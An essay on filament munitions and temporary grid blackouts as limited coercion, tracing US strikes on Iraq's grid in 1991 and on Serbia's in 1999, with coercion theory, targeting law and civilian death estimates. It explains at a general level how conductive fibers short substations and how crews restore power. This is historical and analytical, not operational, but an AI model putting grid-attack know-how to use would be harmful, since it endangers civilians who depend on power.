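# Temporary Power Cuts as a Limited Military Strike, from Iraq in 1991 to AI Data Centers

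## How a power grid can be switched off without being destroyed

A state that wants to pressure another without starting a wider war can try to cut off its electricity temporarily. Since the 1990s, some armed forces have had a munition that short-circuits electrical equipment by scattering thin conductive fibers over it. The United States first used such fibers in combat against Iraq in 1991, and NATO dropped a later kind on Serbia in 1999. Other attackers have cut power with explosives or by hacking, and some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed stopping an AI project by cutting power to its data center. In each case, the appeal is largely that a blackout can stop radars, factories or computers at once, and the owner can turn everything back on if the equipment survives. Reversible disablement means stopping a system in a way that its owner can undo without replacing major equipment.

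### Lines, substations and breakers

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how a grid carries electricity from power plants to users. Generators produce electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. Transformers, the machines that change voltage, raise this to between 230,000 and 765,000 volts for long-distance lines, because less energy is lost as heat in the wires at high voltage. Near a city, other transformers lower the voltage in steps, down to 120 or 240 volts for a North American house. Most of these voltage changes happen at substations, which also switch power between lines. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, which takes a long time, so how quickly a grid recovers from an attack depends heavily on whether those transformers survive.

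Much of this equipment stands in the open air, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How the Electricity Grid Works* notes that overhead lines have no insulation. Engineers instead leave enough air between conductors to keep current from crossing. When something such as a tree branch bridges the gap, current surges through it. This is a short circuit, and it can start fires and ruin machinery.

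Grid operators expect short circuits and install protection against them. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Electricity Delivery and its Environmental Impacts* lists switching, protection and control equipment among the usual contents of a substation. Relays measure current and voltage. When the readings show a fault, the relay opens a circuit breaker, a very large switch, to disconnect the line or machine before heat can damage it. Engineers call this a protective trip. Like a household breaker, it protects the equipment by cutting off the power.

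Operators run the grid so that it can lose its most important single generator or line and keep working, so one trip should not black out a country. But a grid stores very little electricity, so generation has to match use from moment to moment, and when a line disconnects, its load shifts at once to the remaining lines. If several parts of the grid disconnect in quick succession, the others overload or the voltage moves outside safe limits, and more relays trip, disconnecting more equipment to protect it. This happened by accident in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, found that voltage rose fast and generators disconnected in a cascade. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the two countries' grids collapsed in less than 90 seconds.

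### What conductive fibers do

A filament munition (newspapers also call it a graphite bomb, soft bomb or blackout bomb) deliberately causes the same kind of fault in many places at once. *CBU-94 "Blackout Bomb"*, from the weapons reference site GlobalSecurity.org, describes the general sequence but warns that the American weapon is highly classified and the public knows few details for certain. A fiber touches high-voltage equipment and gives the current a path. The fiber is far too thin to carry the current and vaporizes, but the electric field ionizes the gas along that path. The ionized gas conducts electricity, and an arc forms that can carry far more current than the fiber could. The relays detect a short circuit, the breakers open, and that part of the grid loses power.

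The fibers start the fault, but the grid's own relays and breakers cause most of the outage, which is why the damage can be slight. Nobody can guarantee that it will be, because the outcome depends partly on how well the other side has maintained that equipment. According to GlobalSecurity.org, an electrical arc melts some metal where it touches, can injure people or start fires, and can blow equipment apart if it is very powerful.

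Restoring power takes two steps. Crews first remove the fibers, because any that remain can cause a new short circuit when the current returns. Operators then restart the system piece by piece, adding generators and customers together to keep supply and demand in balance. According to Slate's *A Bomb That Drops Spools of Wire?*, an explainer from the time of the 1999 strikes, clearing the fibers takes "just a few days", and the United States used the weapon to limit long-term damage to civilian infrastructure. Restoration time covers both steps and is counted from the loss of power until most users have it back. In Spain's 2025 blackout, which left no fibers to clear, the restart alone took from early afternoon until the following morning.

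The United States has used these weapons in war, while other states are known mainly for announcing them. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV released an animated video of a ground-launched missile that scatters 90 submunitions over a mock substation, whose electrical equipment then fails. Defensemirror.com's *China Reveals Weapons to Destroy Power Grids* (2025) dates the release to June 26, 2025. Kyiv Independent's *China unveils its new 'graphite bomb'* relays the accompanying claim of a "complete loss of electricity" over 10,000 square meters. That is one hectare, about enough to cover a single installation, so the extent of the blackout would depend on what that installation supplies. CCTV credited a report by the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation but, as TASS's *China develops new type of weapons, presumably to disable power grids* points out, gave neither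 a name nor a type for the weapon. Asia Times read the video as a signal about Taiwan's grid. The animation is weak evidence that the weapon works or that China's military has it in any number.

South Korea said in 2017 that it had developed a graphite bomb and was ready to use it against North Korea in a war, but it didn't pick the companies to develop a gliding version until 2020. North Korea announced tests of a carbon-fiber weapon in April 2026.

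### Three meanings of "reversible"

People who describe these weapons as soft or temporary tend to conflate several claims. An engineer who calls a strike reversible usually means that the equipment survives. A government that promises a brief outage means that power will return soon. People living through the blackout also care whether the harm to them and to the economy can be undone.

A strike can leave grid equipment intact and still cause deaths, which restoring power cannot reverse. A strike at noon might trip the substation that feeds a hospital without damaging any transformers, so that power returns by midnight. Until then, the hospital depends on backup generators, which may carry only part of its load and work only if they start and have fuel. A patient at home on an electric breathing machine may have a battery, but could still die before the power returns.

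A power cut can also cause harm more slowly, by stopping water pumps. The pumps are undamaged and restart when the power returns. But while they are stopped, pressure in the pipes falls, taps run dry, sewage treatment may stop, and people drink whatever water they can find. Someone infected that day may not fall ill until after the power is back. In Serbia in 1999, NATO meant to shut down army radar and communications, but the outages also affected hospitals, public transport, and water and sewage systems, according to the Kyiv Independent.

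The 2025 Iberian blackout gives some idea of how many people a power cut can kill even without bombing and in mild weather. The outage lasted about ten hours, and by seven the next morning Spain had recovered roughly 99% of its demand. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compares the number of people who died in Spain and Portugal that week with a modeled estimate of how many would have died if the power had stayed on. It estimates that Spain had 167 more deaths than expected over the day of the blackout and the next two days, compared with an official count of seven, and that most of these excess deaths were among women aged 85 and over.

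The estimate is uncertain. Its 95% credible interval runs from 28 to 300, Portugal shows no clear excess, and Spain's excess is no longer clear over the full week. Konstantinoudis and Riou think some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. Even so, it would be hard to call the blackout harmless, though it was about as short and clean as a national blackout gets. Officials in the two countries attributed eight deaths to it, four of which resulted from makeshift light, heat or power, for instance from carbon monoxide produced by a generator indoors.

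Economic losses are only partly recoverable. A factory can make up some lost output with overtime, but it cannot recover a batch that spoiled when the power failed. The 2003 blackout in North America lasted up to four days in parts of the United States. The Task Force cites U.S. cost estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion and a net loss of 18.9 million working hours in Canada.

People also don't know at the start of a blackout that it will be short. *When the lights went out*, a study of Portugal's health service during the 2025 outage, reports that the authorities learned after half an hour that repairs might take up to 24 hours. Hospitals have to ration fuel as if the outage will last that long. In a war, they would have less information about how long it might last, and the enemy might strike again.

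The length of an outage does not always match the amount of physical damage. Undamaged machinery may stay out of service for weeks if nobody can clear it safely or restart it, while a grid with plenty of spare lines can route power around a wrecked substation within hours.

### Why an attacker might want the grid intact

Limited war aims stop short of defeating or ruining the opponent, and the opponent can accept and survive them. Someone on the other side must still be able to agree to them. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) includes an extract in which the strategist Thomas Schelling says that even in 1945 the United States wanted a Japanese government that could still order its soldiers to surrender.

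A power cut can serve such aims through punishment or denial. Coercion by punishment inflicts or threatens pain, which is meant to make holding out worse than giving in. Coercion by denial makes the opponent's plan fail, so that holding out becomes pointless. In *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems*, Griffith (1994), a US Air Force major, reviewed American attacks on power systems from the Second World War to Iraq and found four purposes: lowering civilian morale and making the war more damaging for political leaders, which are forms of punishment, and hampering military operations and slowing war production, which are forms of denial. He concluded that such attacks made sense only to slow war production, and only in a long war of attrition against a country without outside help. Leaders who go to war are usually resolved enough to endure a blackout, and their armies have generators.

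In practice an attacker may not choose between the two. Schelling observed that it was never quite clear whether the great naval blockades were supposed to make war unendurable for the people or to starve the armies of supplies, and that planners had no need to decide so long as either purpose seemed legitimate. A blackout is ambiguous in the same way. If it lasts long enough or spreads widely enough, the target country may conclude that it faces economic war, meaning a campaign to damage its whole economy and not just one military function.

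Schelling also made the argument for leaving the target standing. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) traces the modern study of coercion to his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. That book's opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes brute force, which succeeds by being used to take or destroy something, from the power to hurt, which gets another person to do something. The power to hurt is "most successful when held in reserve", because the victim is moved by the damage still to come. The thing under threat therefore has to be worth saving. "Live captives have often proved more valuable than enemy dead," Schelling writes, and hostages are the purest case. He also found the idea in Thucydides, where King Archidamus of Sparta advised treating the enemy's land as a hostage, since people give way more readily while they still have something to lose (reprinted in Isegoria's *We are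 dealing with a process that is inherently frantic*, 2026).

Once an attacker has burned out a grid's large transformers, it can no longer threaten to do so, and the victim has one less reason to settle. If the grid is only switched off, or has been restored but could be cut again, the attacker can still threaten to destroy it. Schelling also acknowledged that an attacker often has to do a little harm before its threat is believed, and a short blackout could serve that purpose.

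Schelling's conditions require the pain to stop if the victim complies and continue if it refuses. But the outage from a filament strike ends when the repair crews finish, whether or not their government has conceded anything, and the attacker cannot end it early to reward a concession. Any bargaining power must therefore come from the threat of another strike and a believable promise to withhold it if the victim complies. For the blackout to work as coercion, the victim also needs to know what the attacker is demanding.

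### The law on dual-use targets

A power station that supplies both barracks and homes is called a dual-use target because it serves military and civilian users. The term has no legal standing of its own, as Mark Lattimer explains in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026). An object is either a military objective, which forces may attack, or a civilian object, which they may not. To count as a military objective, it must make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralization must offer a definite military advantage at the time. A plant that the army draws on usually meets this test, even if civilians use most of the power. Because the definition also covers neutralization, an attacker must meet the same test to switch the plant off as to destroy it.

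An attack that passes the test is still unlawful if the expected civilian death, injury and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, which include considering a less harmful weapon.

Lawyers disagree about how much of an attack's indirect harm a commander must weigh. Lawfire's *Two distinct reasons striking Iran’s power plants is lawful* (2026), a post that takes a permissive view, relies on the Pentagon's law of war manual. Under the manual, a commander should weigh the deaths of patients soon after a connected hospital loses power, but may leave out remote harms. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that attackers must also consider "reverberating effects", the indirect harm from an attack. Deaths like those in Spain, which were spread over two days and mostly among the very old, are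 roughly where the two views begin to differ.

The manual also leaves "temporary disruptions to civilian life" out of the calculation, so on the American view a short power cut is much easier to justify than destroying a plant. The duty to take precautions also favors a temporary cut. When President Trump threatened in 2026 to destroy every power plant in Iran, Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* asked why the United States would not disable the plants temporarily instead. It said that American munitions and cyber operations can often do this, and that the law may require it.

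## Iraq, 1991: filaments and high explosives against the same grid

The United States struck Iraq's grid with filaments in the opening minutes of the Gulf War, on January 17, 1991. Iraq had occupied Kuwait the previous August, and an American-led coalition was going to war to force it out. Ordinary warheads hit the grid the same night, bombs followed for weeks, and Iraqi engineers switched off some power plants themselves. Iraq ended up with almost no public electricity, but the filaments caused only part of that loss.

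### The grid and the plan

Before the war, Iraq had a modern electrical system. Griffith puts its capacity at 9,500 megawatts, most of it at 19 generating stations. Other counts are 20 or 25 stations, presumably because the cutoff between large and small plants differs. Peak demand in 1990 was about 5,160 megawatts, a little over half of capacity, so on paper Iraq could lose several stations and still supply everyone.

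The plan to attack this system began in August 1990, when Colonel John Warden and a Pentagon staff drafted a six-day air campaign called Instant Thunder, according to *On Target*, an official US Air Force history of the strategic bombing (Davis 2002). Ten of the campaign's 84 targets were electrical. Warden wanted above all to isolate Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, from his armed forces and his people, and cutting the power would help. Iraq's air defense network, called Kari, ran its computers and communications on the public power supply. Without that power, each missile battery would have to fight alone with its own radar, and ministries would depend on badly maintained backup generators. Griffith calls the intended result "strategic paralysis", which is a form of denial.

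The planners hoped the blackout would also serve as punishment, though they were vaguer about how. Brigadier General Buster Glosson, who ran the planning cell in Saudi Arabia, thought a dark capital would show Iraqis that Saddam could not even keep the lights on, and might loosen the regime's hold. Some of his colleagues in Washington who had traveled in the region argued that losing power would change little in a country where farmers still plowed by hand. Others replied that oil money had made city people dependent on electricity.

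One of Instant Thunder's five goals was to "minimize damage to enhance rebuilding". According to Davis, the planners added it with postwar diplomacy in mind and to avoid condemnation for needless destruction. The plan changed a great deal before January, but the idea of sparing the most expensive electrical equipment survived, at least on paper.

### The first night

The first bombs hit Baghdad at three in the morning, and about ten minutes later CNN reported that the whole city had lost power. Tomahawk cruise missiles had struck six power plants and transformer yards around the capital, including Dawrah, its largest plant. Some of the missiles carried a secret warhead called Kit-2, which scattered spools of carbon fiber over the outdoor equipment and short-circuited it.

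Witnesses at the Dawrah and Taji plants later told a team of Harvard public-health researchers that aircraft had dropped "metallic nets". The Americans kept the warhead secret for another year, so the witnesses could not have known what they had seen. When plant workers cleared the fibers from part of the yard, the wind would blow more onto it from the surrounding fields within a day.

Davis thinks the fibers cut power to Baghdad and its air defense headquarters at once, perhaps more reliably than explosives would have. Less than an hour later, drones and aircraft carrying no bombs flew toward the capital to provoke its defenses. The Iraqi batteries turned on their radars and left them on, and American crews fired 67 radar-seeking missiles at them in about twenty minutes. If the blackout had disabled the Kari network, as Davis believes it apparently had, this was the clearest military benefit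 of the filament strike. But the drones were meant to make the Iraqis turn on their radars with or without a blackout, and nobody has established how many radars the missiles destroyed.

The filament attack seems to have lasted one day. Davis finds no sign that the Americans used the filaments again, and says that conventional attacks later disabled the plants for longer. The U.S. Department of Defense's *The Air Campaign Against Al Muthanna* reports that 73% of the 260 successful Tomahawk launches came in the first three days and none after February 1, probably because the missiles cost too much for the size of their warheads. Crewed aircraft kept bombing power plants into February.

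### Where the 85% comes from

A common claim is that the Kit-2 warhead knocked out 85% of Iraq's electricity. GlobalSecurity.org's page *CBU-94 "Blackout Bomb"* states, without giving a source, that missiles packed with spools of carbon fiber "deprived Iraq of 85% of its generating capacity".

The number is about right for the war as a whole but much too high for the filaments, so somebody probably credited them with the result of the whole campaign. According to Davis, the first missile salvo damaged plants that produced 14% of Iraq's electricity, and only some of those missiles carried fibers. By the end of the war, attacks had damaged about 88% of Iraq's generating capacity or cut it off from the grid. The remaining 12% was in small plants that had not been attacked and could probably serve only their own neighborhoods. Griffith puts what was left even lower, at under 300 megawatts, or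 about 3% of prewar capacity.

The first night's outage could have exceeded 14%, because relays can trip well beyond the place where a fault begins. Baghdad's lights all went out even though missiles had hit only some of the equipment that served it. But such a trip lasts hours or days unless something else keeps the plant down, and Iraq's losses deepened over weeks. Coalition forces attacked eleven power plants in the first two days and seven more later. One of the main American planners was not convinced until January 23 that even half the system in central and southern Iraq was off. Pilots were still seeing lit towns in the north.

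The first attacks cut Dawrah, Taji, a third Baghdad plant and Bayji, farther north, off from the grid but left most of their generators and turbines intact. These four plants had about 2,600 megawatts between them, more than a quarter of Iraq's capacity, and in principle their owners could have restarted them fairly soon. But by the time crews had dealt with the disconnection, further raids had done enough damage to generators, turbines and transformers to keep the plants out for the rest of the war. Dawrah and Taji are also the only two places where witnesses described the nets, so the 1991 war doesn't show how long it takes to restore power after a strike with filaments alone.

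Iraqi operators also turned off a good part of the grid themselves. According to GlobalSecurity.org, they responded to the fibers by opening circuit breakers. On January 19 the manager at Nasiriyah, a southern plant with almost 9% of national capacity, disconnected it and stopped generating, although it could still have run. Other engineers did the same, some to protect their machines from disturbances on the failing grid and some hoping that the bombers would spare an idle plant. Gellman (1991) reports in *Allied Air War Struck Broadly in Iraq*, a *Washington Post* investigation, that the Iraqis shut down whatever remained of the national grid between the sixth and seventh days. One American target planner told him that no electricity was flowing by then.

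The attacks on electric power were a small part of the campaign. Griffith puts them at 215 sorties, about 1% of the American total, a figure he took from the Pentagon's final report to Congress. He does not say whether it includes missiles. Gellman gives the same figure and lists Tomahawks among the weapons used, which suggests that it does. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website and a weaker source, gives a little over 200 sorties by crewed aircraft and mentions the cruise missiles separately, so it remains unclear whether the 215 includes missiles.

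The number of targets has also been misreported. Musings on Iraq's *The 1991 Gulf War* (2016) says the 215 sorties bombed 28 power plants, but Iraq had fewer than 28 large plants. Gellman's figure of 28 referred to "key nodes" of the electrical system, and strike records show attacks on 18 plants and nine separate transformer stations.

### Who still had electricity

The blackout probably did not paralyze the people it was aimed at. Griffith has firsthand evidence, because the Iraqis shot down his F-15E on January 19 and held him for 42 days. Most of the places he saw in Baghdad had no power, but the underground headquarters of military intelligence had lights, heating, ventilation and a working kitchen every time his captors took him there. A regional headquarters of the intelligence service had its own generator and a working elevator, which he rode down to his cell.

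Other prisoners had different experiences. Bob Simon, a correspondent for the American network CBS, reported that the power was off in the places where the Iraqis held him, including the intelligence service's main headquarters. Rhonda Cornum, a US Army doctor captured near the end of the war, had to wait for surgery in Baghdad because the surgeons had no electricity.

The prisoners saw too little from captivity to show how well Saddam could reach his generals. The Pentagon told Congress that losing the main power supply so early had helped reduce Iraq's ability to respond to attacks. Davis is more cautious about the overall bombing of leadership and communications, writing that without unbiased Iraqi sources, no outsider can be certain how effective it was. The prisoners' accounts do suggest that Iraqi intelligence got priority for generators, while a surgical ward could be left without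 one.

### Why bombs hit the generator halls

President George H. W. Bush had asked the planners to limit lasting damage to Iraq's economy, and Glosson wrote a memo telling units to aim at transformer yards, switching yards and control buildings, and to spare the generator halls, boilers and turbines. But bombs hit boilers and generator halls about as often as they hit the yards.

Part of the explanation is that Glosson's memo reached some units only in early February, after the heaviest attacks on electricity were over. According to GlobalSecurity.org, the daily orders specified exact aimpoints at power plants for the first three days and only sporadically after that. When the orders gave no aimpoints, planners at the air bases had to choose their own, and some chose generator halls, which the standard targeting manuals listed. The Air Force had long trained its targeting officers to prefer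 large buildings, a practice dating from when bombs could not reliably hit small ones.

A second reason, which has more to do with temporary power cuts as such, is that the planners had trouble telling whether a plant was out of action. They apparently had no photographs of any power plant in central or northern Iraq until January 21, and a plant that has tripped, or that its manager has switched off, can look from the air like one that is ready to run. They also wanted the power to stay off until the war ended, so aircraft went back, and most plants took between two and five attacks. The hydroelectric station at Samarra was apparently not running when the war began. The Iraqis started it up in late January, and bombers then damaged it extensively.

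The Hartha plant near Basra fared worst, with 13 attacks. American planners feared that it could power the pumps that would fill Iraq's defensive trenches in Kuwait with burning oil, so they made it a standing backup target for Navy and Marine aircraft with bombs left. After the war, American analysts concluded that far fewer strikes would have brought down the national grid.

Even following the memo exactly would not have made the bombing reversible in the way the filaments were. According to Gellman, US analysts estimated that a bombed transformer yard or switching yard would take about a year to repair with Western help, and a generator hall about five years. The restrained option with high explosives therefore meant an outage of about a year and the replacement of major equipment.

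### Leverage after the war

The coalition had publicly described the damage to civilian life as limited and unintended. Two weeks into the bombing, its commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, said the coalition had never intended to destroy all of Iraq's electrical power, because civilians would "suffer unduly". But by June 1991 some of the officers involved were telling Gellman that they had wanted to damage valuable facilities that Iraq could not repair without foreign help, and that they had bombed some targets, especially late in the war, mainly for postwar leverage.

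Warden argued on the record that Saddam could not restore the electricity himself, so the coalition could offer to let people in to fix it once he agreed to its terms. "It gives us long-term leverage," he said. Another Air Force planner wanted Iraqis to understand that if they got rid of Saddam, the Americans would gladly help them rebuild. A third officer said that attacking infrastructure was a way to speed up the effect of United Nations sanctions. Lieutenant General Charles Horner, who commanded the air campaign, called the psychological effect of the blackout on ordinary Iraqis only a "side benefit".

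Planners could want both quick reconstruction and leverage. Davis explains that they expected Saddam to fall and meant to help a new government restore power quickly, which would make that government popular. Damage that Iraqis could repair only with foreign help would have suited this plan well.

It is less certain whether leverage guided the choice of electrical targets. The briefing slides of August 1990 record the goal of easing reconstruction. The talk of leverage comes from postwar interviews, when officers had to account for more damage than they had said they wanted. William Arkin of Greenpeace, a prominent critic of the bombing who inspected many of the sites, said in early 1992 that he had found no evidence of deliberate damage for postwar leverage. But Warden had led the work on the original plan and was in a position to know what the planners hoped for. The Pentagon declined Gellman's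 written requests to explain the military relevance of the 28 electrical targets. The evidence suggests that some planners saw lasting damage as useful, but does not show that the coalition as a whole adopted it as policy.

The damage to Iraq's grid lost much of its force as leverage within about eighteen months. Early forecasts were grim. *Baghdad May Not Have Full Power for a Year*, a Reuters dispatch published in the Los Angeles Times in early 1991, quotes a senior Iraqi engineer who said the raids had destroyed all ten of the capital's substations, a claim no one else had confirmed. By June 1991, Iraq had restored 20 to 25% of its prewar capacity, according to Gellman. That was around 40% of peak demand in 1990, but Pentagon analysts still compared it to what the country had in 1920.

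Iraq then restored its power faster than the Americans had expected. Davis reports that it had regained much of its generating capacity by mid-1992, despite the embargo and without the foreign help that Warden had thought indispensable. Observers had expected the main Baghdad plant to take two years to recover, but by then it was reportedly running at 90% of its prewar level, and the capital got through a very hot summer without a blackout. The government had put Baghdad first, so these reports are weak evidence about the provinces. Musings on Iraq argues that the destruction has affected Iraq ever since, although sanctions and later wars make that hard to test.

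### Water, sewage and deaths

A United Nations mission that visited in March 1991 called conditions "near apocalyptic" and said the lack of power had paralyzed the country, according to Musings on Iraq. With water and sewage treatment stopped, sewage got into the water supply and disease spread. The Harvard team, which visited most of the country's power plants, found that the bombing had damaged or destroyed 17 of 20 and judged 11 of those total losses. It also reported sharp rises in gastroenteritis, cholera, typhoid and malnutrition among children.

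Researchers agree much less about how many people died. The best-known number comes from the Harvard team, which projected that at least 170,000 children under five would die over the following year from the delayed effects of the war. Gellman notes that the Pentagon did not substantively dispute it. But the team published its projection in May 1991, before most of those deaths could have happened, and people have since repeated it as if it were a count.

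Arkin's estimate of 70,000 to 90,000 deaths rests on better evidence. It uses a survey of Iraqi households from later in 1991 and compares deaths from April to December with the January rate, which it treats as normal. Arkin attributed the excess mainly to the lack of electricity for water and sewage treatment. Beth Osborne Daponte, a demographer at the US Census Bureau, estimated that the war's indirect effects on health killed about 100,000 people or somewhat more. Her total covers every indirect cause, not just the blackout.

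The main dispute is over what caused the deaths. Sanctions remained in force after the ceasefire. Iraq's rulers crushed uprisings in the north and south, gave their own officials first claim on supplies, and refused the United Nations' conditions for selling oil to pay for food and medicine. Defenders of the air campaign argue that these decisions, and Saddam's survival in power, explain much of the death toll. Davis dismisses the complaints about public health as "breast-beating" and points to how quickly the grid recovered.

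That last argument is weak, because a grid largely restored by mid-1992 came too late for people who drank contaminated water in the summer of 1991. The argument about sanctions and the regime is stronger, and it means no one can assign a precise share of the deaths to the loss of electricity. But even a small share could exceed the number of Iraqi civilians killed directly by bombs, which Greenpeace estimated at 2,278. If the loss of electricity caused only one in twenty of the deaths in Arkin's lower figure, it would have killed 3,500 people.

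The filaments probably added little to this toll. Most of these deaths came months after crews could have cleared the last fibers, while the country was still waiting to repair its transformers and generator halls. The filaments alone would have stopped the pumps for days, which could still be dangerous but is much less likely to start an epidemic.

### What Baghdad could have inferred

The coalition's formal war aims were limited to getting Iraq out of Kuwait and restoring Kuwait's government. Human Rights Watch observes that the United States promised explicitly and repeatedly to minimize harm to civilians. An Iraqi leader who believed those statements, and who knew that the first strike on the grid had used fibers, might have concluded that the Americans meant the power cuts to be temporary.

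He had little reason to read it that way. While some Tomahawks were cutting off Baghdad's power, eight others hit the Presidential Palace and six hit the headquarters of the ruling Baath Party, all within about five minutes. In slides from August 1990, American planners had promised a regime "destroyed or impotent", and the attack must have looked much like that from inside the palace. Nobody told the Iraqis that part of the strike was temporary, because the warhead was secret. Instant Thunder had called for a propaganda campaign to tell Iraqis that the target was Saddam, not them, but Davis reports that American bureaucratic problems and the fears of the Arab states hosting the coalition stymied it.

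Iraqi engineers were better placed to notice the restraint, because they could see that the turbines at Dawrah were intact under the fibers. But bombs soon followed, and the engineers could not have known that Glosson's memo existed or that some units had not received it. From the strikes on the power plants, they could reasonably have concluded that the Americans had abandoned restraint within a week, or had never intended any.

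It was also unclear what Saddam would have to do to get the power back. During the war, the planners hoped the bombing would push him out of Kuwait without a ground battle, but it did not. Afterward, Warden described a bargain in which Saddam would accept the coalition's terms and get his grid repaired. His colleague's version required Iraqis to overthrow Saddam first. A ruler might accept Warden's bargain to end a blackout, but he has no reason to concede anything if the power will return only after his overthrow. Saddam stayed in power and rebuilt the grid himself.

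## Serbia, 1999: from temporary blackouts to bombed substations

Eight years after the Gulf War, the United States used filaments against Serbia, and this time NATO stated its demands publicly. American aircraft blacked out most of the country on the night of May 2, 1999, without wrecking its grid. Three weeks later, NATO attacked the grid with high explosives. On June 3 the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, accepted NATO's terms.

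The war was about Kosovo, a province of Serbia where most people were ethnic Albanians. (Serbia and the much smaller Montenegro together made up Yugoslavia.) Serbian forces were driving Albanians from their homes, and NATO began bombing on March 24 to stop them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (1999) lists five NATO demands. Serbia had to end the expulsions, pull its forces out of Kosovo, admit a NATO-led force, let the refugees return and negotiate a political settlement. The aims were limited because Milosevic could meet all five demands and stay in office.

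### A strike that France could accept

For more than five weeks, NATO did not attack the power supply. Lieutenant General Michael Short, the American commander of the air campaign, had wanted to hit Belgrade as hard as the coalition had hit Baghdad in 1991 (Haulman 2015, *The U.S. Air Force in the Air War Over Serbia, 1999*). After the war, according to PBS, Short complained that politics had influenced the choice of targets and argued that NATO needed to "go after the head of the snake". His superior, General Wesley Clark, gave priority to attacking Serbian troops in Kosovo. Clark also had to keep 19 governments together, and later wrote that no target was more important than "NATO cohesion".

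Those governments could be hard to satisfy. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth, 2001), a study by the research institute RAND for the US Air Force, reports that the Dutch refused to approve an attack on Milosevic's palace because it contained a Rembrandt. But Milosevic did not give in within days, as many leaders had hoped he would, and television showed the refugees' suffering every night. At a summit in Washington on April 23–25, NATO's leaders resolved to do whatever it took to win. On May 1 the alliance's council approved a longer target list with more infrastructure.

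President Jacques Chirac of France still objected to bombing Belgrade's electricity supply. According to a later *Washington Post* report cited by Lambeth, he opposed using high explosives that would disable the grid for any length of time. American planners worked behind the scenes with French officers and found an alternative, a munition that could turn off the power for at least a few hours, and Chirac agreed to it. He evidently objected more to lasting damage than to the blackout itself, so the outage's short duration, which an air commander might have seen as a weakness, helped get the attack approved.

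The weapon was a newer type than the one used in Iraq. GlobalSecurity.org's page *CBU-94 "Blackout Bomb"* gives BLU-114/B as the name of the small canister that holds the fibers. The bomb that carried the canisters was first known as the CBU-94, though Lambeth calls it the CBU-104 and other writers the CBU-102. *Filament bombs are 'psychological' weapons*, a wartime analysis in The Irish Times, reports that the US Navy developed the filament bombs to confuse air defense radars, and that their usefulness against power supplies was discovered by accident.

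### Two short blackouts

On the night of May 2, F-117 stealth aircraft dropped the munition on five transformer yards, at Obrenovac, Nis, Bajina Basta, Drmno and Novi Sad. About 70% of Serbia lost power. That figure may come from NATO. *SRT News Summary 3 May 1999* (1999), in which the international administrator's office in Bosnia (OHR) summarized Bosnian Serb broadcasts, says NATO spokesman Jamie Shea gave it at a briefing on May 3.

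Engineers in Belgrade described a bomb that tripped circuits without physically damaging the plant, according to *Refugee Flow from Kosovo Continues, Relief Groups Brace for More* (Porth, 1999), an official US report of a Pentagon briefing on May 3. The report put the outages at up to seven hours. RFE/RL's *Yugoslavia* (1999) reported the same day that power was gradually returning. Lambeth, citing William Arkin, the critic who had inspected bomb sites in Iraq, writes that some 500 workers took 15 hours to clear enough fiber to restart the equipment. The two times may measure different things, because grid operators can sometimes supply customers by another route while crews are still cleaning a yard.

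NATO struck again on the night of May 7 to undo the repairs. Haulman writes that repeat attacks with the same weapon cut most of the electricity again, but he gives no percentage. This time the crews cleared the fibers within four hours. Anđelković-Lukić and Radović (2024), in *NATO attack on FR Yugoslavia in 1999*, describe workers using hand tools and vacuum cleaners, and sticking leftover fibers to the soil with diluted starch. Cole (2000), in *Warplanes*, a short note on the military website StrategyPage, says that the wind kept blowing fibers in from the ground and nearby trees, as it had at the Iraqi plants.

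Anđelković-Lukić and Radović also say that Serbia's whole power system was once down for 70 hours. They do not date this outage, which is far longer than any described in other accounts of the filament strikes. The later bombing may have caused it.

Their laboratory work is more useful. The two researchers, from the Military Technical Institute in Belgrade, examined samples of the fibers dropped on Serbia under an electron microscope and used X-rays to identify the elements in them. Each fiber was glass with a bonded layer of aluminum, the part that conducts electricity, and not carbon as the nickname "graphite bomb" implies. Cole reports that the Serbs had also given samples to Russia, and that Russian analysts found the same two materials.

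The researchers have much weaker evidence for their claims about health. They write that almost all the workers who cleaned up the fibers died soon after the war, and mention leukemia. They base this on what union leaders and managers in the power industry told them, cite no medical records, and do not say how many workers there were.

NATO said that the first blackout, on the night of May 2, temporarily turned off Serbian military computers and air defense systems. But Serbian crews shot down an American F-16 that night, and according to Lambeth they fired more surface-to-air missiles than on any other night of the war. They may have fired many of them before the power went out, and launches generally rose and fell with the number of attacking aircraft, so the count does not prove that the blackout failed. Still, it makes it hard to argue that the blackout disarmed them.

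### What NATO said the blackouts meant

NATO spokesman Shea said the strike was meant to cut off electricity to airports, military headquarters and the command network, according to The Irish Times' *War Briefing* for the war's 40th day. He also said NATO had taken "every precaution" to ensure that hospitals had backup generators. Since NATO could not install generators in Serbian hospitals, he presumably meant that planners had checked which hospitals had them.

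Pentagon spokesman Kenneth Bacon argued that even a brief outage helped. He said it disrupted command and control, caused confusion when important computers shut down suddenly, and made the Serbs run generators on fuel they needed for other things. The point about fuel had some merit, because NATO had already wrecked most of Serbia's oil refining and a European Union oil embargo had just taken effect.

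But the spokesmen were also making a threat. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Shea as saying that "NATO has its finger on the light switch" and could turn the power off "whenever we want to". The magazine left words out of the quotation in two places, so the full remark may have been more qualified. Bacon said that such "inconveniences" would continue as the campaign intensified, that NATO would be adding new targets, and that the Serbs could stop the outages by meeting NATO's demands.

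This was much closer to coercion as Schelling described it than anything the coalition told Iraq during the Gulf War. The Serbs knew what NATO wanted, had just seen a sample of what would happen if they refused, and still had a working grid to lose.

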